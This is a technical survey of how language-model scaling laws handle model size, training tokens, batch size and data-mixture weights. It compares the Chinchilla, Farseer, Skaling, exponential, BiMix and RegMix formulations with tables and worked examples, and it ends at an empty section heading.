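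To estimate the full effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to simulate training for 20 models in the size range of the Kaplan study, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Leaving embeddings out of the count gave an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, the exponent with embeddings stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 across the schedules they tried.

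Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan study with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected its methods step by step. The results below are for a web-text dataset.

| Training and counting | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Kaplan study | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
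| Including the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| With a shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| With a matched learning-rate schedule as well | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| With tuned optimiser settings instead of the matched schedule | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because that figure includes a later adjustment for batch size. Without it, Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88.

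The last layer converts the model's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it has as many weights as the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues used about 1.6 billion tokens of warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, for every model. For the small models, this was often longer than the best length for the whole run. They adjusted the weights after each batch of about half a million tokens, so the small models got only a few hundred adjustments.

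Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the last row, the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, and the exponent still matches Chinchilla's. Lowering the learning rate during training reduces the loss considerably but hardly changes which model size is best.

These experiments were much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, but for Chinchilla's compute, the final fit predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The errors that Porian and colleagues found shrink as models grow, so they matter most in studies that use small proxy models to plan a large one.

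### Errors in the parameter counts

The parameter counts of the models in the Chinchilla study are uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculates them from the models' published dimensions. Counts from a standard formula differ from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 3.6% to 15.2%, while a modified formula matches the reported counts for 44. The uncertainty has little effect on the best ratio, which stays near 20 tokens per parameter with any of the three sets of counts.

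The study then distorts the counts on purpose and refits the law each time.

| Change to the parameter counts | Effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same factor, from 0.001 to 1,000 | Moves to a different level but stays constant as compute grows |
| Add 4 to 40 million to each | Rises with compute |
| Subtract 4 to 40 million from each | Falls with compute |
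| Exaggerate the differences between models | Falls with compute |
| Reduce the differences between models | Rises with compute |
| Add random noise | Becomes higher and much less certain, with little trend |

Multiplying every count by the same factor changes only A, so the exponents stay the same. If all the counts are double their true values, the best ratio comes out about half as large.

Adding a constant to the parameter counts distorts the fit more because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of large ones. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this kind of error. Across the constants tested in the study, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no clear trend. With β at 0.366, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 7.7 at the low end of that range and raise it by a factor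 of 2.6 at the high end.

The study convincingly shows that Chinchilla's recommendation is robust to the actual ambiguity of up to 15%. But every refit used the same losses and formula, so the study can't show whether the formula is right.

### Do model size and data interact?

In the Chinchilla law, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however many tokens the model trains on. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that this is not true. Their own law, Farseer, has the form

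L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) / D^β(N)

so that both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with model size. Each of the three functions has three constants, making nine in total. The team tested it on six runs outside the range of the fit, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, get a similar interaction from a single extra constant:

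L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. With k below 1, extra parameters help more when the model also has plenty of data. For example, suppose k is 0.5 and both terms in the brackets start at 0.5, so the part of the loss above E is 1. A larger model that reduces the first term to 0.14 lowers this part to √0.64 = 0.80, a gain of 0.20. If more data has already reduced the second term to 0.14, the same larger model lowers this part from 0.80 to √0.28 ≈ 0.53, a gain of 0.27. Under the Chinchilla law, the two gains would be equal.

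The team first checked for this interaction without assuming any law. They compared neighbouring runs in the Farseer data and found that the gain from a larger model mostly increased with the number of tokens.

The formula for the best split of compute stays the same. For any positive k, a smaller sum in the brackets gives a smaller loss, so the N and D that minimise the sum also minimise the loss. Like E, k does not appear in the formula for the split. The recommended split can still change, because fitting the new loss formula gives different values for A, B, α and β.

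Videau and colleagues compared the three laws on the Farseer data and on 134 training runs of their own at Meta. The table gives the mean relative errors on runs they left out of the fits.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, within the fitted range | 0.77% | 1.73% | 0.41% |
| Farseer data, larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer data, more tokens | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
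| Farseer data, much larger runs | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta data, within the fitted range | 0.81% | 1.66% | 0.33% |
| Meta data, larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta data, more tokens | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
| Meta data, much larger runs | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

Skaling has the lowest error in every row, though only by a little for the largest Farseer runs. The nine-constant law has a much higher error here than in the tests of Li and colleagues. Videau and colleagues had trouble fitting it and tried several methods, including the original one, so some of its error may come from the fit and not the formula.

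The same may be true of the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues also fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels out, and estimated E afterwards. This cut the Chinchilla law's error on the largest Farseer runs from 2.46% to 0.79%, well below Skaling's. On the largest Meta runs, the error fell only to 3.67%, so the additive formula does seem to be the main problem there.

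E is also poorly determined in the new law. On the Farseer data, the fitted k is 0.41 and the fitted E is 0.03, whereas the Chinchilla law gives an E of 0.45. A low k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly, which leaves less of the loss to attribute to E. No run was large enough to separate the reducible part from E, so the low E doesn't mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

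The three laws disagree about how the ratio of tokens to parameters should change as compute (C) grows, even though all three fits use Farseer data. Under the fitted Chinchilla law, the ratio grows very slowly, as C^0.03. Under Skaling, it falls as C^−0.11. Li and colleagues find that it rises steadily. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the fitted Chinchilla law and between 20 and 40 under Skaling.

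Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have high ratios of tokens to parameters. This is weak evidence, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use. Videau and colleagues give better evidence by directly estimating where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally. The resulting ratio fell with compute C as C^−0.14 or C^−0.15, depending on the method.

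However, the ratio rises with compute in the Skaling fit to the Meta data, so the falling ratio isn't a general rule. On the original Chinchilla data, k is 0.77 and the new law is about as accurate as the old one. The teams used different data and training settings, and either could change how strongly model size and data interact.

### Batch size

D also leaves out how a developer divides the tokens into batches. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the data term with one term for the batch size in tokens, M, and one for the number of training steps, K:

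L(N, M, K) = E + A / N^α + P / M^p + Q / K^q

Since D = MK, larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data. For a fixed D, the batch size that minimises the loss grows as a power of D and does not depend on N. With this batch size, the last two terms combine into a single power of D, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. In the main fit, the best batch size is 0.667 × D^0.566, or about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 100 billion tokens.

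Runs with a poor batch size still help the fit. Schaipp got nearly the same rule for batch size with only 28% of the runs. But E, A and α differed widely between two datasets, and on one of them E was close to zero, which is impossible for real text.

### Fitting more constants

Researchers needed hundreds of runs to estimate the Chinchilla law's five constants, and B is still uncertain by more than half its value. Laws that include the data mixture can have dozens of constants, and their runs have to cover different mixtures as well as different values of N and D. A difference in a single constant, such as a higher E for one language than for another, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Predictions on held-out runs are a better test of a law, because errors in its constants can cancel out in the predictions.

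Czech and colleagues note that many extensions of the Chinchilla law add linear terms, whose constants least squares can fit directly, so the difficult search grows only with the number of exponents. This makes the fit more stable, but it can't add information that the runs don't contain. Bootstrapping the recommended mixture as well as the constants would show a developer how much the decision depends on which runs were used in the fit.

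## Why the law has no term for data composition

The Chinchilla law has no term for data composition because Hoffmann and colleagues used the same data mixture in all the runs they fitted it to. The fitted values of its five constants therefore reflect the effect of that mixture.

### One mixture for every run

The runs used MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of six text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues list the following shares for their main runs and for Chinchilla. Gopher's shares differed slightly.

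| Source | Share of tokens | Share for Gopher | Passes over the source in 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 45% | 48% | 1.24 |
| Books | 30% | 27% | 0.75 |
| C4 (filtered web text) | 10% | 10% | 0.77 |
| News | 10% | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub (code) | 4% | 3% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 1% | 2% | 3.40 |

The loss in the law is measured on this same mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss, since no run went through the whole corpus.

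No number of runs like these can show the effect of composition. Suppose the law had a term for code, γ × h_code, where h_code is GitHub's share of the tokens. That share is 0.04 in every run, so the fit determines only the sum E + 0.04γ, which is 1.8172 in the corrected fit. An E of 1.8172 with γ = 0 fits the runs exactly as well as an E of 1.8572 with γ = −1, but for a mixture with 50% code the two versions predict losses 0.46 nats apart. The same problem affects any term that would let A, B or the exponents depend on the mixture.

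The constant E absorbs the data composition because it is a perfect predictor's loss on the mixture. That loss is the average of the predictor's losses on the domains, weighted by h, plus a small extra loss from having to infer which domain a text belongs to. If E were 2.0 for prose and 0.5 for code, a mixture with 4% code would have an E of about 1.94, and one with 50% code would have an E of about 1.25.

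### The check on C4 and GitHub

Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether their results held for other data by repeating the equal-compute experiment on C4 alone and on GitHub code alone. They used the same tokeniser and four compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^21 operations. The last column below follows from the best model size and the 6ND rule.

| Training data | Exponent a (for N) | Best model for Gopher's compute | Tokens per parameter |
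|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveText | 0.49 | 63 billion | 24 |
| C4 | 0.50 | 73 billion | 18 |
| GitHub | 0.53 | 59 billion | 28 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concludes that its results do not depend on the dataset as long as training lasts less than one epoch. This is reasonable for the split between parameters and tokens, but it rests on little evidence. The check covered only two datasets, C4 and GitHub code, which were both already part of MassiveText, and Gopher's training compute is 576 times the largest budget in the check.

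*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) argues that the best ratio varies considerably between datasets and estimation methods. As an example, it gives a best model size of 40 billion parameters for the original mixture and 73 billion for C4. But the 40 billion figure comes from the full formula, which has faulty constants, while the 73 billion figure comes from the equal-compute method. The equal-compute method gives 63 billion for the original mixture, which is much closer to the C4 figure.

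The loss depends on the dataset. In the plots for this check, all the losses on C4 are above 2.0 nats and all those on GitHub are below 1.0. The two datasets can still have similar splits of compute between parameters and tokens, because the exponent a = β / (α+β) does not contain E, A or B. The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on A and B only through B/A, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

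Two invented datasets both have α = β = 0.35. Dataset 1 has E = 1.9, A = 400 and B = 1,140. Dataset 2 has E = 0.6, A = 200 and B = 570. The three models use the same compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss on dataset 1 | Loss on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 2.483 | 0.891 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.466 | 0.883 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 2.483 | 0.891 |

The best model has 1 billion parameters for both, at 20 tokens per parameter, but the losses differ by almost 1.6 nats.

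More compute can reduce loss by different amounts even when a is the same. Exponents of 0.2 for both N and D give a = 0.50, and so do exponents of 0.5. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would remove 37% of the reducible loss in the first case and 68% in the second.

The check also leaves out transfer between domains. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the C4 models' loss on C4 and the GitHub models' loss on GitHub, but not how well a model trained on C4 predicts code.

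### Assumptions behind D

Describing a corpus by a single number, D, involves three assumptions:

- Tokens are interchangeable, so a billion tokens of one text are worth as much as a billion of another. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that corpora of equal size can differ in redundancy, diversity, noise and relevance, and recommends that scaling studies report how they selected and filtered their data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a parameter for data quality to the Chinchilla law for the same reason.
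- Tokens are fresh. This was nearly true of the runs used in the fit, since a run on MassiveText starts to repeat Wikipedia only after about 410 billion tokens. Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia more than three times. Heavier repetition needs a correction to D.
- The test text comes from the same distribution as the training text. A developer who trains on general web text and cares about medical questions or Swahili can't rely on this.

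Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data is high-quality, though they called this speculative.

### Separate laws for six datasets

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues ran a broader version of the C4 and GitHub check. They trained 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on each of six datasets, using the same tokeniser throughout, and fitted a Chinchilla law to each dataset. The last column gives the approximate loss, calculated from their constants, of a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of a dataset and evaluated on that same dataset.

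| Dataset | E | A | B | α | β | a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | 1,640 | 4,200 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 2.01 | 2,050 | 6,020 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.00 | 2,520 | 7,160 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| SmolLM Corpus (educational text and code) | 1.55 | 2,440 | 6,920 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
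| ProofPile 2 (mathematical text) | 1.33 | 3,770 | 3,590 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.86 | 7,750 | 4,190 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

E varies by a factor of 2.5, while a stays between 0.45 and 0.50. SmolLM Corpus and FineWeb-Edu are real datasets that come close to the invented example. They have the same a, and their values of A differ by no more than 4%, as do their values of B, but their values of E differ by 0.45 nats.

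A and B are hard to compare between datasets with different exponents. StarCoder's A is almost five times FineWeb's, but its capacity term for a 1-billion-parameter model is less than half as large, because its α is higher.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found a simple relation between the losses on two datasets:

L1 ≈ K (L0 − E0)^κ + E1

L0 and L1 are the losses of two models with the same N and D, each trained and tested on its own dataset. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. A reducible loss of 1 nat on FineWeb-Edu therefore corresponds to 0.63 nats on StarCoder, and 0.5 nats corresponds to 0.29. The relation predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters well, although they used 20 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

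If the relation were exact, the best model size for a given amount of compute would be the same for every dataset. L1 rises whenever L0 rises, so the same N and D would minimise both.

The Chinchilla formula does not fit this relation unless κ is 1, because raising the sum of its two reducible terms to another power gives a different formula. The team therefore preferred a modified law:

L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

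This is the Skaling formula with the inner exponent of D fixed at 1. With it, a lies between 0.50 and 0.52 for all six datasets, and the value for StarCoder rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The apparent difference between code and web text in the best split may therefore come from the choice of formula. The differences in E barely change.

The team also tested models on text from datasets they had not trained on. When models were trained on web text with little or no code, further improvement on web text brought smaller and smaller improvements on code. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, the team estimated that with unlimited parameters and data, the loss on the correct answer would be 2.12 nats after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder. Since the test is the same in both cases, this limit can't be just the entropy of the test text.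 A law for a fixed target therefore needs an E that depends on the training data.

### Does the data change the best split?

The evidence on code is contradictory. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. Their Chinchilla fit has exponents of 0.485 for N and 0.298 for D, which gives a = 0.38, far below the 0.53 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for GitHub. They then trained three more models with a larger compute budget of 5.36 × 10^21 operations each.

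| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on code (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, with a loss 1.2% lower than the one with 20. This is good evidence that 20 is too low for this data and training setup. It is weaker evidence of a difference between code and prose, because the team took its prose results from other studies, and training settings alone can change the exponent a lot.

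Scaling also differs between programming languages. In a separate study with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a Chinchilla law to 60 runs for each of seven languages. Python had the largest exponents, and Rust's were notably smaller. The irreducible loss was lowest for C# and highest for Python, which the team attributes to C#'s strict type system and Python's more varied style.

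*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) proposes that the harder data is to compress, the more of the compute should go into tokens. Pandey generated artificial languages from grammars of increasing complexity and measured how far gzip, a standard compression program, could shrink the text. The simplest language shrank to about 11% of its original size and the most complex to about 61%. The constants fitted to these two extremes imply that a falls from 0.55 to 0.20. In further tests, the constants still changed when the vocabulary size stayed the same, but hardly changed between grammars with similar compressibility.

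Real code compresses better than prose, so by Pandey's rule it should favour parameters over data. Luo and colleagues found the opposite, and their evidence is stronger. Pandey's runs used at most 100 million tokens, and four of the five fitted values of E, the irreducible loss, are negative, one of them −1,693. A cross-entropy can't be negative, so the other constants from these fits are also doubtful.

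Pandey also cites the 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a brief comparison of datasets, its developers found that the exponent for model size increased with data quality. They suggested that high-quality text is more logical and easier to predict after enough training. This would mean that developers who improve their data should put more of any additional compute into model size.

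Other results show no such shift. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares several methods of selecting training documents from two large pools of web text. The best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every method and did not change noticeably with compute. The selected datasets were all web text, though, so they probably differed from each other much less than code differs from prose.

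Mixing text with images gives a more direct test, because the same models can be scored on both. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on both from the start and varied the number of multimodal tokens per text token. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens separately for text loss and multimodal loss. For text, the exponent a stayed near 0.65 in every mixture. For multimodal data, it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.3, so the best split shifted modestly towards tokens. These exponents are not comparable with Chinchilla's 0.50, partly because the team left embedding parameters out of N.

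The mixture affected the text loss even though the exponent for text was stable. A model trained with 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token needed about 10% less compute on text tokens than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. It needed about 17% more compute in total because it also had to process the multimodal tokens.

The type of data may matter more for audio. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) finds that a Chinchilla-like split works for text and vision, but audio benefits more from extra parameters than from extra tokens.

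### An early law for several sources

Researchers had proposed scaling laws for mixed data before Chinchilla. Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, predicted a model's loss from the size and composition of its training set. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes the setting as a training set of n examples from k sources in given proportions, used to predict the excess loss on a chosen test distribution. Unlike the Chinchilla law, Hashimoto's law separates the training mixture from the test distribution, but it does not describe the trade-off between data and model size.

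Hashimoto used the theory of optimal experimental design, which deals with choosing the most informative measurements, to derive a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) that can be fitted with a few training runs. The function reached an R² of about 0.9 on two standard supervised learning tasks, even when it extrapolated substantially. On machine translation and question answering, it reached about 0.83, while many of the simpler methods compared did worse than random.

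*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) suggests an even simpler baseline, which adds up a separate power law for each type of data. It is easy to fit and interpret, but it assumes that each type affects the loss independently. A billion tokens of prose would then change the loss on code by the same amount whether the model had trained on a little code or a lot.

Luo and colleagues found otherwise in 234 further runs, half on data that was 30% natural language and half on data that was 70%. A moderate amount of natural language lowered the loss on code when code was scarce, but raised it at larger compute budgets. A mixture law must therefore account for how the sources affect each other, and possibly for how that effect changes with N and D, as the joint law of Shukor and colleagues does.

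## Predicting loss from mixture weights at one model size

The simplest mixture law fixes the model size N and the number of training tokens D, so that only the mixture weights h affect the loss. A developer trains a few dozen small models, each on a different mixture, then fits the target loss as a function of h and finds the weights that minimise the fitted function. Because every weight lies between 0 and 1, predicting the loss of a new mixture is mostly interpolation.

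### An exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, first released in 2024, began with two domains. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from a domain's loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For more than two domains, they extended this to

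L_i(h) = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij h_j)

where L_i is the loss on target domain i and the sum runs over the training domains j.

- c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. It applies only to the chosen N and D, so it is not the irreducible loss E of the Chinchilla law.
- k_i sets the size of the part that depends on the mixture.
- t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. The lower it is, the more domain j helps.

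Ye and colleagues interpret a negative t_ij as a sign that domain j helps with domain i, but only the differences between these values matter. The weights sum to one, so adding 1 to every t_ij and dividing k_i by e leaves the predictions unchanged.

They fitted four candidate formulas to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, tested them on eight others, and chose this one. Its average error on the held-out mixtures was 0.037 nats on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. A formula with a separate exponential for each training domain did about as well but needs seven constants per target instead of five. The other two were off by 0.33 and 0.22 nats on code. The team ruled out a power law in the share because its predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. A model trained on no code still has a moderate loss on code because of what it learns from other text.

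When the M training domains are also the targets, the law has M(M + 2) constants, or 63 for seven domains. The team found that the number of mixtures needed for a good fit grows much more slowly than the number of constants, because most domains have little effect on each other. With the Pile grouped into five broad domains, training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, while training on code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

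The exponent is a weighted average of the t_ij, so for a single target domain, the lowest predicted loss comes from training only on the domain with the lowest t_ij. Mixing training domains can be best only if the target combines several domains that need different data. A developer who does not know what the target contains can model it as a blend of hidden domains, each with its own exponential, and fit their shares along with the other constants. Ye and colleagues used 30 hidden domains in their later experiments.

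### A two-domain example

Suppose that small runs on domains A and B give these two laws. The numbers are invented.

L_A = 2.0 + exp(−1.5 h_A)

L_B = 1.2 + 0.8 exp(−3 h_B)

The developer wants the lowest average of the two losses. At the best mixture, moving a little more weight from B to A lowers L_A by exactly as much as it raises L_B:

1.5 exp(−1.5 h_A) = 2.4 exp(−3 h_B)

Replacing h_B with 1 − h_A and taking logarithms gives

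h_A = (3 + ln(1.5/2.4)) / 4.5 ≈ 0.56

| h_A | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.741 | 1.273 | 2.007 |
| 0.40 | 2.549 | 1.332 | 1.941 |
| 0.50 | 2.472 | 1.379 | 1.925 |
| 0.56 | 2.432 | 1.414 | 1.923 |
| 0.70 | 2.350 | 1.525 | 1.938 |
| 0.80 | 2.301 | 1.639 | 1.970 |

The average loss is very flat near its minimum. Equal shares are only 0.003 nats worse than the best mixture, and any h_A from 0.39 to 0.72 is within 0.02 nats of it, which is about how much the loss changes with a new random seed. But as h_A rises across that range, the loss on A falls by 0.22 nats and the loss on B rises by the same amount. A developer who cares slightly more about one domain, or has little data for the other, can therefore move the weights quite far without much effect on the average.

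Because the average loss is nearly flat around its minimum, choosing a mixture from an imperfect fit also raises the loss only slightly. If the developer overestimated the 0.8 in the second law by 50%, the recommended h_A would be 0.47, and the average loss would be 0.006 nats above the minimum. But when two methods' mixtures differ only slightly in average loss, the difference is hard to distinguish from noise.

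### From small runs to a large one

Fitting the exponential law directly to a large model would require many large runs. Ye and colleagues avoid this by using three laws in sequence:

1. For each small model and mixture, fit a power law to the loss during training and extend it to the number of steps in the large run.
2. For each mixture, fit a power law in model size to the results of step 1 and extend it to the size of the large model.
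3. Fit the exponential law to the results of step 2 and find the weights with the lowest predicted loss.

The paper uses separate laws for training steps and model size because fitting all the constants of the Chinchilla law at once was unstable in its trials. The third step of the method uses only predicted losses, so any errors in the first two carry over into the choice of mixture.

The team tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open corpus with seven sources. The target was the validation text of the Pile. They trained smaller models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, with 30 billion tokens per run. The resulting weights were very different from RedPajama's defaults.

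| Source | Default weight | Chosen weight |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 12.5% |
| C4 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Books | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| ArXiv | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| StackExchange | 2.0% | 12.5% |

(The paper prints 93.75% for books, which must be 9.375%, since the other weights add up to 90.625%.)

With the chosen mixture, the large model matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture in 73% of the training steps. The paper's headline figure, that the default mixture would need 48% more steps to catch up, is extrapolated from the default model's loss curve. The chosen mixture also did better than mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE, two earlier methods that adjust the weights while a proxy model trains.

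This is good evidence that the procedure can find a useful mixture, but the default was a weak baseline because it was not designed for the Pile. The predicted losses were also lower than the actual losses, which the team attributes to the scaling laws for training steps and model size, but the predicted order of the two mixtures was correct.

By the 6ND rule, the search's 80 small runs used about 5.7 times as much compute as the one large run. Ye and colleagues expect the search to take between a fiftieth and a fifth of the final run's compute if the first two laws can extrapolate much further. In one check, a law fitted to the first 40,000 steps of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted its loss well up to 250,000 steps. *Chameleon* (2025), which chooses weights with a single proxy model, estimates that it uses about a hundredth as much compute as the nested method.

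Researchers can also avoid the nesting by putting N and D inside the mixture law, as Shukor and colleagues do.

### A power law in one domain's share

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, combine the share of a single domain with the length of training. Their law, BiMix, is

L_i(h_i, s) = (A_i / h_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

where s is the number of training steps. The second factor falls towards C_i as training continues. The first multiplies the whole loss, so doubling a domain's share lowers its loss by the same percentage at every stage of training. With an α_i of 0.05, for example, the reduction would be 3.4%.

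BiMix has five constants per domain, although four would be enough because A_i only rescales B_i and C_i. For the 22 domains of the Pile, it needs 110 constants to cover all training lengths, while the exponential law needs 528 for one length. Ge and colleagues suggest that as few as two mixtures could be enough to fit BiMix.

The models trained for up to 200,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens, with the loss measured every 5 billion tokens. BiMix predicted the final losses with an average error below 0.2%, and below 1% on the worst domain. This was an easy test, since the fit included measurements from the same runs up to 95 billion tokens.

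Predicting new mixtures is harder. The team fitted BiMix to four mixtures and predicted the loss curves of two others. The average R² was about 0.97 on the Pile and 0.99 on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. On the worst Pile domain it was 0.79. Each R² compares the law's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the mean loss of one training run. Loss falls a lot during training, so a law can get a high R² by following that fall, even if it predicts the differences between mixtures poorly.

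The main weakness of BiMix is that its predicted loss for a domain doesn't depend on which other domains are in the mixture. If code makes up 30% of the data, the predicted loss on code is the same whether the other 70% is mathematics or film subtitles. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) plotted each domain's loss against its share of the data for hundreds of tiny models. On logarithmic axes, the points for a collection of mathematics problems lay close to a straight line, as a power law requires. For most other domains, including general web pages, the share alone predicted the loss poorly.

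*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* offers a reason why a model's loss on one domain depends on the other domains in the mixture, even when they share no specialised knowledge. A model of limited size learns the skills that lower its training loss most. If the weight of one domain rises, learning its rarer skills lowers the training loss more, and those skills can take up capacity that the model would otherwise use for another domain. The capacity left for a domain such as code therefore depends on which other domains are in the mixture and how hard they are to learn.

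The power law also predicts an infinite loss for a domain with no training data, so BiMix can't be used for such a domain. In the experiments, domain shares ranged from 0.07% to 73%.

### Regression without a fixed formula

In RegMix, Liu and colleagues used a standard regression program to learn the relationship between mixture weights and loss, without choosing a formula in advance. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, using random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. They then fit the regression to predict loss on the Pile's web pages from the mixture weights.

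They tried two kinds of regression. Linear regression multiplies each domain's weight by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Among all possible mixtures, the one with the lowest predicted loss therefore always puts the entire weight on one domain. LightGBM adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can split on one weight and then on another, so the effect of one domain can depend on how much of another is present.

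A fitted regression can predict the loss for a million mixtures in under ten seconds. RegMix takes the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted losses and averages their weights. Averaging makes the choice depend less on the error in any one prediction, and it raises the loss only slightly because the loss is usually flat near its minimum.

| Models used for the test | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, LightGBM |
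|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 60 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 |

All the tests used new mixtures. RegMix predicts how mixtures will rank for a larger model, not the model's loss, and it assumes that this ranking stays the same as models grow. For the same amount of compute, 512 small models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave a better ranking than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each, so training more models helped more than training each one for longer.

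RegMix's 512 runs together took about 2% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. A model of that size averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks when trained on the RegMix mixture, 46.8 with DoReMi's weights, and 45.1 with the weights chosen by the Pile's creators. DoReMi needed about ten times as much compute as RegMix to find its weights. A model trained only on the Pile's web pages also averaged 46.8, without any search, so using more web text accounts for much of the gain over the creators' weights.

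*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* compares these methods on 64 models with 1 billion parameters from the RegMix study. It fits each method to some of the models and tests it on the rest, averaging the errors over all 17 domains.

| Method | Constants | MRE | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| RegMix | – | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
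| Additive law of Shukor and colleagues | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| The paper's own law | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The exponential law has the highest relative error, but its average error in nats is less than half that of BiMix. Its errors must have been concentrated in domains with low losses, where a small error in nats is a large percentage of the loss. The comparison puts two methods at a disadvantage, because the exponential law has 19 constants for each target and fewer than 64 runs to fit them to, and RegMix was designed for hundreds of runs.

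### The right formula with the wrong constants

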